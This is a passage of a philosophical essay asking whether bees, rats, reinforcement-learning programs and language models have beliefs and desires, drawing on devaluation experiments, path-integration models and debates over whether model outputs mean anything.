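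Cruse and Wehner's simulated insect is a more serious rival because they designed it to explain how ants and bees navigate. It uses one path integrator for trips in both directions, and a separate "motivation network" sets whether the insect is heading out or home and which food source it is after. Each landmark memory works only on the kind of trip where the insect learned it, so on the way home the insect doesn't react to a landmark it learned on the way out. The memories compete, and normally one wins and sets the direction. Cruse and Wehner deny that this last step amounts to a central decision, since every design has to end in the animal's single motor system.

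This network avoids the waste and keeps information separate from goals, but not every goal can draw on every piece of information. The duplication argument therefore counts against sealed modules, but it doesn't establish Carruthers's claim that bees can combine any goal with any information.

Cruse and Wehner propose an experiment that could count against their own design. Suppose an ant has learned that there is food at two sites, one 100 metres east of its nest and the other 100 metres north. Someone catches it as it leaves the nest and carries it to the eastern site, which is now empty. Its running total is still zero, so their network would send it 100 metres north, where there is nothing. An ant that could subtract one stored location from the other would go north-west, straight to the food. The experiment tests for a cognitive map, a single representation of how places lie relative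 to one another. Carruthers doesn't require such a map for beliefs, and thinks bees would have them even if they stored only the way between the hive and each site.

### How a mind made of modules can pass

A module can't use outside information while it works, but any other process can use its results. A bee's path integrator, for example, only has to send the bee's position to a process that also receives the bee's current goal, and doesn't need to register hunger itself. A mind made entirely of modules can therefore meet Carruthers's conditions, as long as the modules' outputs are combined when the animal chooses what to do.

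Le Moël and colleagues' circuit shows how simple such a meeting place could be. Its steering cells compare the direction the insect is facing with the direction it should go, and turn it left or right to reduce the difference. To send it to food, a memory neuron alters the path integrator's output so the steering cells receive the signal they would get if the insect were on the far side of the nest. Steering "home" from that imaginary position takes it to the food. The same cells can also steer it home or from one food source to another, depending on which memory, if any, is active. Something still has to choose the memory, and in the simulations a rule written by the researchers does this, not a model of hunger or thirst.

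Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, objects that a modular bee may have no single idea of its hive. The bee navigates by gravity and smell inside the hive and by the sun outside it. If separate modules handle these tasks, one might represent the hive as smelling of wax and the other as blue, and the bee could never combine the two. He allows that mechanisms for integrating the modules might answer the objection. The bees' dance is some evidence of such a mechanism, because the dancer converts an angle from the sun into an angle from the vertical, and her followers convert it back. This passes information about direction between the modules, though perhaps no other information.

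Carruthers later came to doubt that even humans have a central place where beliefs and desires meet. In *Being in the Workspace, from a Neural Point of View*, Wu quotes him as denying that the central mind has any workspace where goals and decisions can be active. But beliefs and desires could meet without a workspace of that kind, such as in a few steering cells in a bee.

### What to look for in a neural network

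Carruthers's conditions seem to fit a computer that manipulates symbols better than a neural network. Calvo Garzón (2008), in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, points out that a network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so no particular part of the network is the belief that nectar lies to the north. But networks can recombine what they have learned. Jeffrey Elman trained one on sentences in which "boy" was never the object of a verb, and it still predicted "boy" after "the girl talks to". By contrast, Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, argues that bee navigation is evidence for a language-like system of inner symbols.

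Calvo Garzón warns that if we relax the conditions so that networks meet them, we may have to accept that plants meet them too. During the night, some plants turn their leaves towards where the sun will rise, and they keep doing so for up to four days without tracking the sun.

We can relax the conditions without going that far by asking what a state does instead of how the network stores it. A piece of information can count as discrete if researchers can change it without changing the rest, even if it is spread over thousands of units that also do other things. The network must also be able to use the information for different tasks. Suppose a network controls a robot in a building with a battery in the north room. If researchers change the recorded location to another room, the robot should go to that room when its task is to fetch the battery, and avoid it when its task is to stay away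 from batteries. As far as anyone has shown, the plant's record of the sunrise fails this test because it only turns the leaves.

The robot should also have a separate goal state. Changing that state should switch the robot from fetching the battery to fetching a key, without changing the network's record of where either object is.

Finally, the system has to combine its goals with its information to choose what to do. Suppose that in one run the robot is fetching the key from the east room. In another run it is fetching the battery from the north room, and the key is in the west room. Researchers copy what they take to be the goal state from the first run into the second. If the robot still goes north, the copied state isn't controlling its choice. If it goes west, the network has combined the new goal with its own information about where the key is. If it goes east, the researchers copied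 an instruction to go east, not a desire for the key.

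## The view that an agent must know what its actions bring about

Researchers can easily change what a rat wants by making it dislike a particular food, though they cannot copy a goal from one rat to another as they could with the robot. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson based a criterion for belief and desire on experiments of this kind. They proposed that an animal acts from a belief and a desire only if its action depends both on what it knows the action will bring about and on how much it wants that outcome now. A rat pressing a lever for food pellets would have to believe that pressing brings pellets, want pellets, and press for those reasons.

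Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, add that the practical difficulty is telling when explanations by belief and desire are wrong, since it seems natural to explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light this way. Watching animals in natural conditions doesn't help much, because evolution has fitted many fixed reactions to the circumstances an animal usually meets. These reactions look sensible until someone changes the circumstances.

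In one reported experiment, a pigeon pecked at a light because the light had always come before food. The experimenter then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked. The pigeon kept pecking and got no food, until the light no longer predicted food and the pecking died away. Food then began to follow the light again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. It resumed pecking even though it got food only when it didn't peck, so it evidently wasn't acting on a belief about what pecking did.

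### Devaluing the outcome and breaking the link

The main test is outcome devaluation. Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016) describe the standard version in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*. Rats learn in separate sessions to press one lever for food pellets and another for a sugar solution. The experimenter then gives them free access to one of the two until they no longer want it. (Other experimenters inject a drug that makes the rats ill after eating it.) The rats then get both levers at once for the first time, and neither delivers anything. They typically press more on the lever for the food they still want.

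Manohar and Akam (2017), in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*, explain why researchers give a rat no food when testing what it will do for food. Suppose a rat has learned only that pressing the left lever is good, and not which food it produces. If the lever kept delivering pellets the rat no longer wanted, the rat would learn during the test that pressing left is no longer good, and would then choose correctly without ever having known what the lever did. When no food arrives, the rat can choose correctly only by combining what it learned in training with what the food is worth to it now. Using two levers also guards against the possibility that a full or queasy rat just does less of everything.

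Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as ever and breaks its connection with the action. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, describe experiments in which rats learn to press for a reward and then start getting the same reward whether or not they press. They press less afterwards. One way to measure the connection is to subtract the chance of food without a press from the chance of food with one:

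ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

If a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses and in none of the others, ΔP is 0.1. If the experimenter then also gives free pellets in 10% of the other seconds, ΔP is 0. Food still follows a press as often as it did before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely.

Carruthers reports that if a sound accompanies each free pellet, rats keep pressing the lever as if it still worked. He reports that people make the same mistake when they press a space bar to make a figure appear on a screen.

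Contingency degradation is the less decisive of the two tests. The rat keeps getting food throughout, so it could adapt without knowing what pressing produces. For example, if free pellets arrive while it is grooming, it may learn to groom more and so press less. The devaluation test rules this out when no food is delivered during it.

### Stored values and calculated ones

A trained rat might choose a lever in either of two ways. It might have a habit, a response that a situation triggers because it earned a reward there before. A simple habit system keeps one number for each action and adjusts it after each attempt:

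new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The number stored for the action reflects how rewarding the action has been, but not what kind of reward it produced.

Alternatively, the rat's action might be goal-directed. In that case it works out the value of each action when it chooses, from the chance of each outcome given the action and the present worth of that outcome:

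Q(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × V(o)

P(o | a) functions as a belief and V(o) as a desire, and either can change without the other. According to Mannella and colleagues, Nathaniel Daw and others proposed in 2005 that habits correspond to *model-free* reinforcement learning and goal-directed action to *model-based* reinforcement learning. Model-free learning keeps only the running values, while model-based learning also learns what leads to what.

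Suppose a lever delivers a pellet 60% of the time and a chain delivers sugar water 50% of the time, and that each reward is worth 1 to a hungry rat. The rat then eats pellets until another pellet is worth only 0.1.

| Action | Stored value, before and after | Calculated value before | Calculated value after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press the lever (pellets) | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
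| Pull the chain (sugar water) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

Both systems choose the lever before the meal. Afterwards, the goal-directed system goes straight to the chain, while the habit system goes back to the lever.

The habit system soon stops choosing only the lever. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded press reduces the lever's stored value by a tenth, from 0.6 to 0.54 and then to 0.486, which is below the chain's 0.5. The system then switches to the chain, whose value drops to 0.45, and returns to the lever. Because both values fall together, the first minutes of a test are the most informative. If pellets were still arriving, the lever's value would fall towards 0.06 while the chain's stayed near 0.5, and the habit system would soon behave as if it knew which action produced which food.

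Calculating is more accurate after a change, but it takes longer. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models the two-lever experiment with an animal that has both systems and must trade speed against accuracy.

### Rats have to find out what they want

One result complicates the picture of V(o). Rats that become ill after eating a food will keep performing the action that earns it, even though they would refuse to eat it, until they have had a chance to taste it again.

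The same thing happens with hunger and thirst. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on their pressing in a test without food, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Heyes and Dickinson report that rats likewise adjust to a switch from hunger to thirst only if they have already had the sugar solution and the pellets while thirsty.

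Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal directed action*, conclude that an animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by experiencing it in that state, and that the state doesn't act directly on the animal's goals. They call this incentive learning. They contrast it with the pull of a signal for food, which changes as soon as the animal's needs do, without the animal having to taste the food.

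This result supports the claim that rats have something like desires. If illness had suppressed the pressing directly, the rats would have stopped before they tasted the food again, so their pressing depends on something they have learned about the food. The result also shows how easily an experimenter could wrongly conclude that an animal has no desires, which is why Heyes and Dickinson use it as a warning. Feeding rats one food until they are full avoids the problem, because the rats taste the food as they fill up.

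### How practice and brain damage change the result

Long training tends to turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained three groups of rats to press a lever that delivered food about once a minute at most. Eleven rats trained for 2 days, eleven for 8 days and ten for 16 days. Before the test, the rats had free access for an hour to either the food from the lever or ordinary chow, so that they were full either way. They could then press the lever for three minutes, but it delivered no food.

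The rats with 8 days of training pressed less if they had just filled up on the food that the lever used to deliver. Those with 16 days didn't, as expected of a habit. But neither did those with only 2 days, although actions are usually thought to start out goal-directed and become habitual later. The groups were small, and the test could have missed a small effect, but the result makes it risky to treat insensitivity to devaluation as a sign of long practice. After very long training, rats often keep pressing even if they have tasted the devalued food.

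Brain damage separates the two systems more directly. Rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, an inner part of a structure deep in the brain, still press levers, but they press both about equally after one food has lost its value. According to Mannella and colleagues, this happens whether the damage comes before or after training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, has this effect only if it comes before training, so rats seem to need that area to learn what their actions produce but not to use the knowledge later. By contrast, Henry Yin and colleagues found in 2004 that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the striatum, kept adjusting to devaluation after training that made other rats' pressing habitual.

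A rat can act both from habit and on beliefs and desires, and either system may produce the same lever press, so it is misleading to ask which kind of animal it is.

People with brain damage can also have preferences that don't affect their choices. Manohar and Akam discuss a study in which Justin Reber and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The patients pressed keys to get sweet or savoury food from two vending machines, then ate as much as they could of one of the foods. Afterwards, both they and healthy people rated that food as less desirable. The healthy people then pressed for it less often, but the patients pressed for it as often as before. However, the machines kept delivering food in the second session, so the patients may have had trouble learning from new results in general, rather than trouble using their preferences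 to make choices.

### Knowing where things are

Carruthers accepts that rats reason about means and ends, but he denies that an animal has to represent causes to have beliefs and desires. When you remember that there is a beer in the fridge, you start walking without first thinking that walking will cause you to have the beer. A bird that hides seeds can remember hundreds or thousands of locations for months, and generally doesn't go back to the ones it has emptied. It has to combine what it wants with where it is, but it doesn't need the thought that flying in a certain direction will cause it to arrive. Carruthers also sees no reason why a desire has to be learned. Rats eat almost anything, so they have to find out what each food is worth, but a more specialised animal could be born valuing the right food.

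Dickinson could reply that moving towards food is just the sort of behaviour that misled us about the pigeon. Heyes and Dickinson make this point about a bee's supposed cognitive map, which might affect the bee's behaviour without being a belief. We can tell whether it is a belief only by checking whether the bee's behaviour makes sense given what the map represents. In their view, this requires experiments on actions and their consequences.

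Carruthers cites an experiment in which rats found food in two rooms of a maze, one small and dark and the other large and white. The next day, somewhere else, they got food in a large white room and shocks in a small dark one. Back in the maze, they went straight to the white room. He concludes that they had updated their knowledge of the maze. But if the rats could see into the rooms before choosing, a new fear of dark places would explain their choice just as well. If they had to choose before either room was visible, they would have needed to remember which way led to which room.

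The devaluation test can also work with places. *Place vs. Response Learning* explains that experimenters can pair the food from a maze with a drug that causes illness, then test whether the rat still runs to where the food used to be. The maze has no food in it during the test, so the rat can't learn anything new from eating there. If it stays away, it has combined its memory of the place with the present value of what it found there. Carruthers could say that this is enough for belief and desire, whether or not the rat represents its running as the cause of anything, and that seems right. The objection counts less against Dickinson's method than against his demand for specifically causal knowledge, because what matters is that the animal adjusts to the change in value before it can learn from the results.

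### Honeybees that go off fructose

Researchers have devalued a reward for honeybees, the animals for which Carruthers makes his strongest claims. Lai, Despouy and colleagues (2020, *Degradation of an appetitive olfactory memory via devaluation of sugar reward*) strapped bees into small tubes and gave them an odour followed by fructose solution. They kept the 204 bees that learned to extend their proboscis, or tongue, when they smelled the odour. They then repeatedly touched the antennae of one group of 41 with fructose and gave them quinine to drink, which makes bees ill within hours.

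The next day, 56% of these bees extended the proboscis to fructose, compared with 74% to 91% in the other groups. Only 26.8% responded to the trained odour but not to a new one, compared with 52.4% to 65.2% in the other groups. One of those groups had drunk just as much quinine, but at different times from the fructose, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

That comparison matters because an earlier experiment didn't find the same difference. Ayestaran, Giurfa and de Brito Sanchez (2010), in *Toxic but Drank*, tested bees only 90 minutes after the quinine. Responses to the sugar and the odour fell just as much in bees that had received the sugar and the quinine separately, which suggests that the bees were unwell. Waiting until the next day solved this problem. But when Lai and colleagues repeated the procedure with groups of 30, the bees' memory for the odour fell again, while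 their response to the fructose didn't differ reliably between groups. This makes it a little less certain that the memory for the odour fell because the fructose had lost value.

The result suggests that the odour reminds a bee of fructose, and that the bee's response depends on the fructose's current value. But it is weaker evidence of belief and desire than the rats provide, because the bee's response didn't bring about the reward. The researchers delivered the fructose three seconds after the odour began, whatever the bee did with its proboscis. The bee could learn that the odour goes with fructose without learning anything about the effects of its own behaviour. These abilities are separate in rats. Mannella and colleagues report that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex stops rats from adjusting to a signal whose food has lost its value, but leaves them able to choose between levers.

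A closer match to the rat experiment would let bees move freely and learn to push one flap for fructose and another for a different sugar. The researchers would devalue one of the sugars while the bees were away from the flaps, then offer both flaps with nothing behind them.

### Programs that learn from reward

Fred Dretske held that a system acts if it has learned to respond to one of its internal states because that state correlates with something in its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels pictures, would then count as an agent. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" because a certain pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, but it isn't pursuing anything.

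Butlin thinks reinforcement learning provides what AlexNet lacked. AlexNet was trained with the correct label for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. A reinforcement learner gets only a numerical reward, and its actions affect the situations it meets afterwards. It can therefore learn to do something that brings no immediate reward because it leads to a reward later. Butlin thinks this is enough for a minimal kind of agency.

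His main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. It stores an estimated value, Q(s, a), for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and after each action it moves that estimate some way in the direction of the error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that opening a door gives no reward but leads to a room with a coin worth 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and each update corrects half the error, taking the coin for the first time raises the value of taking it from 0 to 5. The next time the program opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of opening the door rises to 2.25. After many games it will be close to 9.

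The program now opens the door because doing so led to the coin, but the number 9 contains no information about coins. If coins became worthless, the program would keep opening the door until it had collected enough worthless coins to lower that number. So DQN would fail a devaluation test. It can count as a minimal agent in Butlin's sense and still have no belief about what the door leads to.

A model-based program can look ahead from the door to the room and from the room to the coin, and work out that the coin is worthless. But if it has to learn from experience what coins are worth, it will not adjust until it has collected a worthless one, much as the rat has to taste the food again. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that programs which look ahead are capable of something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026)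 is stricter about agency itself, defining it in both natural and artificial agents by the ability to model what would result from different actions.

A model-free program can also pass the test if it has trained for it. Suppose its input includes gauges showing how full it is of each food, and it has trained at every level of both. It will have stored a low value for pressing the pellet lever when full of pellets, so it will switch levers without working anything out. The rats had no such training, because they learned to press while hungry.

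### A fair test of a language-model agent

Practice is an even bigger problem with language models, because their training text contains many descriptions of people who stop looking for things that have turned out to be useless. A fair test therefore needs actions whose outcomes the model could have learned about only during the experiment. Suppose an agent has to estimate rainfall and has two tools with the meaningless names "kel" and "dov". By using them, it learns that kel returns readings from ground stations and dov returns satellite readings. Either tool can do the task, but kel succeeds more often, so the agent comes to prefer it.

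The agent then reads, in a message about something else, that the gauges at the ground stations have frozen. The message mustn't mention kel, because an agent told to stop using kel could obey without knowing what kel produces. After that, both tools should return only a confirmation that they received the request, because if kel returned obviously faulty readings, the agent could switch to dov by trial and error.

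Experimenters would also need a control like the bees that drank quinine separately. Some copies of the agent should read equally bad news about something irrelevant, such as frozen gauges in another country. If they abandon kel too, the agent is reacting to bad news in general. Other copies should read that the satellite has failed, and these should stay with kel. If an agent doesn't switch when it should, the experimenters should ask it to choose directly between a ground reading and a satellite reading. Otherwise they won't know whether it failed to use the news or never took it in.

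Experiments on AI agents have an advantage over experiments on rats. Experimenters can save the agent's text just before the news arrives and continue it in hundreds of copies that differ only in the text they are given next.

They could also look for habits by comparing a version of the model that learns about kel only from the text of the current task with versions whose weights have been adjusted by a hundred or ten thousand rewarded uses of it. If the heavily trained versions keep calling kel after reading about the frozen gauges, but can still say that ground readings are now useless, they will resemble Reber's patients. An agent that switches will have combined what it knows about its tools with what the user's task makes valuable, though this wouldn't show that it has lasting preferences of its own.

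## The view that belief needs language, concepts or reasons

A rat that stops pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike has combined what it knows with what it wants. But it probably doesn't understand that it could be wrong about the lever, and for Donald Davidson that would mean it has no beliefs. He is one of several philosophers who set conditions for belief that an animal could fail even if it passed every devaluation test. Language models complicate the argument because they seem to meet some of the conditions that animals fail.

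### Knowing that you could be wrong

Davidson's main argument is that you need the concept of belief to have beliefs, and you need language to have that concept. He supports the first claim with the example of surprise. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket, you should be surprised to reach in and find nothing. He thinks this surprise involves realising that what you believed a moment ago was false, which you can't do without the concept of belief.

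For the second step, Davidson argues that understanding that a belief can be false means understanding that there is an objective world, which may differ from what someone believes about it. He thinks a creature can get this idea only by comparing its own view of something with another creature's, a process he calls triangulation. For example, if two people see a shape on a hill and one says it is a dog while the other says it is a goat, both can tell that at least one is mistaken. Davidson thinks working out what someone else believes requires language, so a creature without language could not make the comparison.

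This view has some merit. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a 25-degree room is wrong by our standards, but nothing in the thermometer treats the reading as a mistake. *Animal Belief* raises a similar doubt about a dog that rushes up to a bone-shaped piece of plastic. The best explanation of his behavior may be that he believed it was a bone, but on this view the explanation's usefulness doesn't show that he literally believed anything.

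Carruthers answers the first step with a simpler account of surprise, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some mechanism in your head receives two pieces of information, that there is a coin in your pocket and that there isn't, and detects the conflict. It then makes you more alert, widens your eyes and turns your attention to the pocket. The mechanism needs information about the coin, but not about your beliefs. A dog could have the same mechanism. Young children are also a problem for Davidson. Most three-year-olds fail the standard tests of understanding that someone else has a false belief, yet it would be very odd to deny that a three-year-old believes her shoes are by the door.

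Robert Lurz challenges the second step. We often attribute beliefs to dogs because of how they behave, even though they don't speak, so an animal could in principle do the same to another animal and compare its own view with the other's. Triangulation requires only that a creature make such attributions, whether or not it is entitled to, so it would not help Davidson to reply that our attributions to dogs are unjustified. Some researchers think that chimpanzees and dolphins attribute beliefs to others, although this is highly controversial.

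### Saying what a dog believes

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes a dog, Fido, who sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and goes out to dig it up. We would naturally say Fido believes there is a meaty bone buried in the yard. But Fido has no idea what bones do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear, and he can't tell a real bone from a plastic one covered in flavoured soy protein. Nobody could explain the difference to him. If a person were this ignorant, we wouldn't say they had beliefs about bones. The same goes for meat, yards and burying, so we seem unable to say what Fido believes, and therefore unable to use his belief to explain why he digs.

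Stich sets this argument against an equally good opposing one, that if beliefs and desires explain why a man fetches a beer, they also explain why a dog fetches a bone. He concludes that the question is moot.

Davidson also thinks we can't determine exactly what an animal believes, such as whether Fido believes that the cat is in the tree or that the small furry object is in the tallest thing in the yard. He adds that nobody can have a belief about cats without a huge number of other true beliefs about them, such as that they are living things. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore reply that no two people share all their background beliefs about cats, so on a view this strict no two people could have beliefs about the same thing.

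David Armstrong replies that "bone" and "yard" only pick out what Fido's belief is about, and leave open how Fido thinks of those things. Armstrong thinks animal psychologists might need generations to find out the exact content of the belief. Stich thinks they would be looking for the wrong thing, because the difficulty comes from how we assign contents to beliefs and has little to do with our ignorance about dogs.

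Carruthers questions whether we must be able to state what a creature thinks for it to have thoughts. Einstein may have had thoughts too sophisticated for anyone else to think, but they would still have been thoughts. Carruthers uses the term "co-thinking constraint" for the assumption that a creature can have a thought only if someone else can share it. He thinks we can instead describe a thought from outside. For example, we can say of the termites in a mound that an ape believes they are there and wants to eat them, without knowing how the ape classifies them.

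This seems right. Researchers could offer Fido real bones, plastic bones, bones that smell of nothing and bone-scented sticks, and see which ones he digs for a day later. The results would show where his category begins and ends, even if no English word matches it. Researchers would need to do this before predicting much, though, because we can't tell from the outside description whether he would be just as happy with a plastic bone.

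### Reasons and evidence

John McDowell holds that only a creature that can appreciate the force of a reason has beliefs or acts intentionally. For him, responding to evidence isn't enough. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, which is good evidence of fire, but it can't consider whether the smoke came from burnt toast, or defend a conclusion when asked, as a person can.

Carruthers replies that humans do weigh reasons, but he sees no good argument for making this a condition of having a mind. We are willing to say what an ape believes whether or not we think she appreciates reasons, so McDowell's condition isn't part of the everyday idea of belief. The difference between the alarm and the person may still be important, though, and McDowell could fairly say that it is what he cares about.

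Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, asks for less. On her view, if you believe something and have sufficiently strong, undefeated evidence against it, you must be able to revise your belief using the psychological mechanisms and skills you already have. You might drop it, suspend it or just hold it less strongly, and you needn't do so voluntarily. Her argument is short:

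1. If you believe something and have strong enough evidence against it, then rationally you ought to revise your belief.
2. If you rationally ought to revise a mental state, you are able to.
3. So if you believe something and have strong enough evidence against it, you are able to revise your belief.

Helton holds that a believer must be able to revise her belief in response to evidence, but needn't be inclined to. Someone who thinks Missoula is the capital of Montana, and hears from a Montanan friend that it is Helena, meets this condition even if she stubbornly sticks with Missoula. But if no evidence could change her mind, Helton would say that she doesn't believe it, even if she sincerely endorses it and acts on it. That is hard to accept. If a man stops eating because he is convinced that his food is poisoned, and nothing could change his mind, his conviction explains why he doesn't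 eat just as a belief would. Helton accepts that her account departs somewhat from how we ordinarily classify such states.

Many animals seem to meet her condition, including the seed-hiding birds that avoid stores they have emptied. Language models can revise too, at least within a conversation. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) told ChatGPT that they had picked a marble at random from a bag of 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence dropped to zero.

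Cappelen and Dever use this example to answer the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who holds that nothing has beliefs about our world unless it can update them on evidence from that world. They also point out that plenty of dogmatic people don't update their beliefs properly. That second reply wouldn't work against Helton, since dogmatic people may still be able to update their beliefs. The marble example would work better, but it shows only that an instance of the model can revise, and a mistake stored in the model's weights may return in the next conversation.

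### Recombining the parts of a thought

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed another condition, the Generality Constraint, in 1982. Anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as Thursday being north of the hive. The idea is that if a thought has parts, its thinker should be able to use those parts in other thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Elisabeth Camp has used the constraint to argue that few animals have thoughts structured in the way our everyday explanations suggest. If Fido can think that he is chasing a cat, he should also be able to think that a cat is chasing him, but perhaps he can't.

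Honeybees seem to meet the constraint as Evans stated it. A bee that can represent some nectar as 200 metres north of home (*a* is *F*) and a hollow tree that would make a good nest as 500 metres east of home (*b* is *G*) should also be able to represent nectar 500 metres to the east (*a* is *G*) and a hollow tree 200 metres to the north (*b* is *F*). Bees dance about both nectar and nest sites at many distances and in many directions, so it is reasonable to think that they can.

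The difficulty comes when we also treat "home" as a part that the bee should be able to replace, because a bee may never represent one possible nest site as north of another. Strictly, the constraint as stated requires this only if the bee can already locate something relative to a nest site. But then a creature could satisfy the constraint just by having very few ideas, so it makes sense to apply it to the relation "north of" itself.

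To defend the view that bees have thoughts, Carruthers weakens the constraint. He thinks each part of a thought must be able to combine with some of the other parts the creature has, but not necessarily all of them. A scout inspects a hollow tree and flies back to the swarm, so it may have no use for the direction from one tree to another. Camp proposes that the ability to recombine concepts comes in degrees, which seems better than arguing about where to put a single cut-off. For example, if a bee has a home, one patch of flowers and two possible nest sites, there are 12 ways to locate one of these places from another.

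| What the bee can represent | Number of the 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Where each site is from home | 3 |
| Where each site is from home, and home from each site | 6 |
| Where every place is from every other | 12 |

A bee that managed six would have thoughts with reusable parts, but it could combine them in fewer ways than a person with a map. Researchers could test for the other six by moving a scout from one nest site to another and seeing whether it flies straight back to the first without going home. Cruse and Wehner propose a similar experiment for ants.

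### Whether a language model's words mean anything

Language models easily recombine words, and can write about cats chasing dogs or dogs chasing cats. But they sometimes fail to combine facts they learned separately, so recombining words may not amount to recombining information. Descartes called speech that declares a thought "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body", and pointed out that magpies and parrots have the organs for speech but never use them to declare a thought. Chatbots produce declarative sentences on any subject, including what it is to have a false belief. Hardly anyone treats this as a certain sign of thought, and the dispute is now about whether the sentences mean anything.

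Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the models' words have no meaning, because meaning requires intentions that the models lack. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to mean the baseball bat. What she said still seems false, since she meant the animal. On their view, Sita doesn't have to think about meaning as she speaks. It is enough that her concept of the animal, and not her concept of the baseball bat, led her to use the word.

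They argue that a language model has nothing that could play this role, because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. They add that the same type of network can process protein sequences, so nothing in the network marks its input as language. In their view, the model's output has only "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They compare the output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out Sita's sentence.

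The point about "bat" is true only of the list of numbers the model starts with. In later layers, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, the list also reflects the context, so "bat" can have quite different numbers after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. Researchers could test whether the difference matters by copying the numbers for "bat" from the cave text into the cricket text and seeing whether the model goes on to write about wings. If it did, the model would have two separate states for one word, much like Sita's two concepts.

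Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a further argument that this wouldn't answer. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. So the weights alone can't determine what the words mean. That is true, but many philosophers think that what is in a person's head doesn't determine what their words mean either. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. This is her only belief about him, and it is false (Gödel proved it), but when she repeats it she is still talking about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's words can likewise get their meaning from the people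 who wrote its training text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as the website did. Saul Kripke made the same point with the example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some very light intention of this kind may be necessary, but see no clear argument either that models have it or that they can't have it.

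### Starting from the answers

Cappelen and Dever think we should start from the observation that when you ask ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands you and answers correctly. They argue that whatever reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and that whatever knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions are evidence of intentions, and intentions are evidence of goals. They offer these links as good evidence, not as definitions of belief or intention, and conclude that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours.

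This lets them reverse an argument like Hattiangadi and Schoubye's. If meaningful speech requires intentions, and ChatGPT speaks meaningfully, then ChatGPT has intentions. They are more confident that it answers questions than of any theory of meaning, and they point out that hundreds of millions of people think it does.

But if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right, and those people were supplying the meaning themselves, they would still find the answers useful and still say that ChatGPT had understood them. Their agreement therefore doesn't help us choose between the two accounts. Cappelen and Dever also suggest that a model believes some things *because* it is disposed to say them. If all its beliefs worked like that, it would be hard for the model to lie.

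They have a better case on grounding, the question of how words connect to the things they are about. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers and learns to predict their replies. It has never seen the things they discuss, and couldn't pick them out if it did. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position. Cappelen and Dever reply that being able to pick something out is far too strict a standard. They have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China, but can talk about them because other people have been there.

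Many current models also process images, so they can meet even the octopus standard for a lot of ordinary words. You can show one photographs of a cave and a cricket match and ask which contains the kind of bat that is an animal. Your eyes turn light into nerve signals before your brain can use it, so it isn't enough for a sceptic to object that the picture reaches the network as numbers. A model that controls a robot has a closer connection still, because it can reach for the bat, miss, and correct its aim. Images and robot control don't provide this kind of connection to Peano, whom nobody can photograph now, and they don't directly address the demand for intentions. But they do mean that only some language models lack perception.

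### What an experiment could settle

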